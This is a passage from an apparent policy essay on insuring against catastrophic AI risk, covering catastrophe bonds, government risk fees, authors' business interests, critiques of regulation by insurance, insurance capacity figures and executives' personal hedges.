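But in the Treasury's exercise, insurers must assume that the attack happens, so the exercise measures the cost of a disaster and not its probability. An insurer needs both to set a premium. I also doubt Carpenter and colleagues' suggestion that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears about AI, because it could show that an imagined disaster would cost little but not that it was unlikely.

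A market might supply some of the missing probabilities. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand more interest from a developer they considered dangerous.

The state could also insure risks that no one else will cover. In one version, developers would pay the government a fee that rises with the danger they create. The government would estimate that danger by surveying experts, including the developers' own, and reward answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. This method is meant to encourage honest answers, although a developer's employees would know that a high estimate could cost their employer billions.

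Such a fee could cover even extinction, because the government collects it before anything goes wrong. With lives valued as in Weil's example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost a developer $80 billion. Nobody would receive a payout for extinction, so this part of the fee would function as a tax on risk.

### Who would profit

Many of these authors have a business interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC, and Trout is a research fellow there. Fortune (2025) reports that Kvist used to work for Anthropic and that Dattani helped run METR, a nonprofit that has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. According to a note in Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he finished the underlying research before joining AIUC, which didn't fund it.

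AIUC's July report also had co-authors from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Insurers and brokers would gain customers from a larger market, and AI companies would benefit from a government backstop. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry dismissed the warnings as part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

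Allen's paper received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing plan he recommends. Carpenter and his co-authors list no work in the insurance business. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but outsiders can't easily check Trout's estimates of price and supply, which come partly from private conversations with insurers.

### The case against relying on insurers

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the best-known case against this kind of regulation in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue that insurers often have too little reason to prevent harm. Safety advice is expensive, customers may resent it, competitors can copy it, and a court might hold an insurer responsible if the advice is bad. They also think advocates give insurers too much credit for deductibles, since a deductible makes customers careful by leaving part of the loss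 uninsured.

Trout accepts much of this but argues that a single compulsory insurer for AI catastrophes would avoid most of these problems, since it would have no competitors and its customers couldn't leave. Even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that mutuals and specialized insurers can reduce losses. But under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do, so a monopoly insurer can keep its claims low by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm its customers cause whether or not they were careful.

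Directors' and officers' insurance, the cover closest to an executive's personal hedge, is a discouraging example. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the American market in the 2000s and found that insurers looked into a company's management before setting a price but then did almost nothing to monitor the company. Insurers didn't even control how much their customers spent on lawyers. This fits the Canadian finding that executives with more cover made worse takeovers. Selling insurance clearly doesn't make a company act as a regulator, though an AI developer's insurer might monitor more closely if it had $2 billion at stake in one policy.

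Others think the government should leave the market alone. Allen reports that Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect AI cover to develop by itself, as insurance against hacking did. They may be right about everyday accidents. But specialist AI policies currently pay at most about $50 million per customer, far too little to make an insurer care about a pandemic.

### Disasters that no insurer could pay for

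In a report, AIUC imagined an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The table compares that figure and the earlier $5 trillion pandemic figure with the money different schemes could raise. The total capital of reinsurers, which insure insurers, is Aon's estimate for the end of 2024.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $100 billion disaster | Share of a $5 trillion pandemic |
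|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's minimum cover for one developer | $2 billion | 2% | 0.04% |
| The American nuclear scheme | $16 billion | 16% | 0.3% |
| AIUC's two private layers, with a $20 billion fund | $20.5 billion | 21% | 0.4% |
| All the capital of the world's reinsurers | About $700 billion | All of it | 14% |

Reinsurers also need that capital for hurricanes and earthquakes, and they would stop selling AI cover long before they ran out of it. The September 11, 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold.

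Private insurers could pay for a serious cyberattack or a local accident, and a government could cover the excess if losses were several times larger. Insurers couldn't pay for a severe pandemic, and a government could do so only by taxing or borrowing from many of the victims. If AI wiped out humanity or permanently took control of it, insurance would be meaningless.

An insurer's losses also stop at the policy's limit. If the limit is $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $3 billion accident as in human extinction. It would have no financial reason to pay for work that prevents only extinction, unless the government made that a condition.

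### Would insurance offset an executive's own hedge?

In principle, an insurance premium could restore some of the caution that a private hedge removes. In the founder model, a founder with a 90% hedge accepts a 10% chance of disaster. If they own the whole company and must insure $2 billion of other people's losses at a perfectly accurate price, they accept only 3.3%. But if they own 1% of the company, they bear only 1% of the premium and all of their own remaining loss, so the insurance reduces the chance they accept by only about 2% of its previous level.

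Inspections look more promising, because an inspector's judgement doesn't depend on how safe the founder feels. An insurer that can refuse cover takes part of the decision away from a founder who has a bunker. In Gross and colleagues' experiment, outsiders with no stake in private protection chose the common solution more often than the players did. The mutual would be a weaker check if the same protected executives sat on its board.

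None of the 2026 proposals described here would make executives bear losses personally. An insurer could do so by requiring them to pay part of any claim against them. German law has required something similar since 2009. When a public company insures its top executives, each must usually pay at least 10% of any loss they are liable for, up to a limit of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. But executives can cover their share by paying for a separate policy themselves. A similar rule for AI executives would have to ban such policies, as British banking rules ban personal hedges against deferred bonuses.
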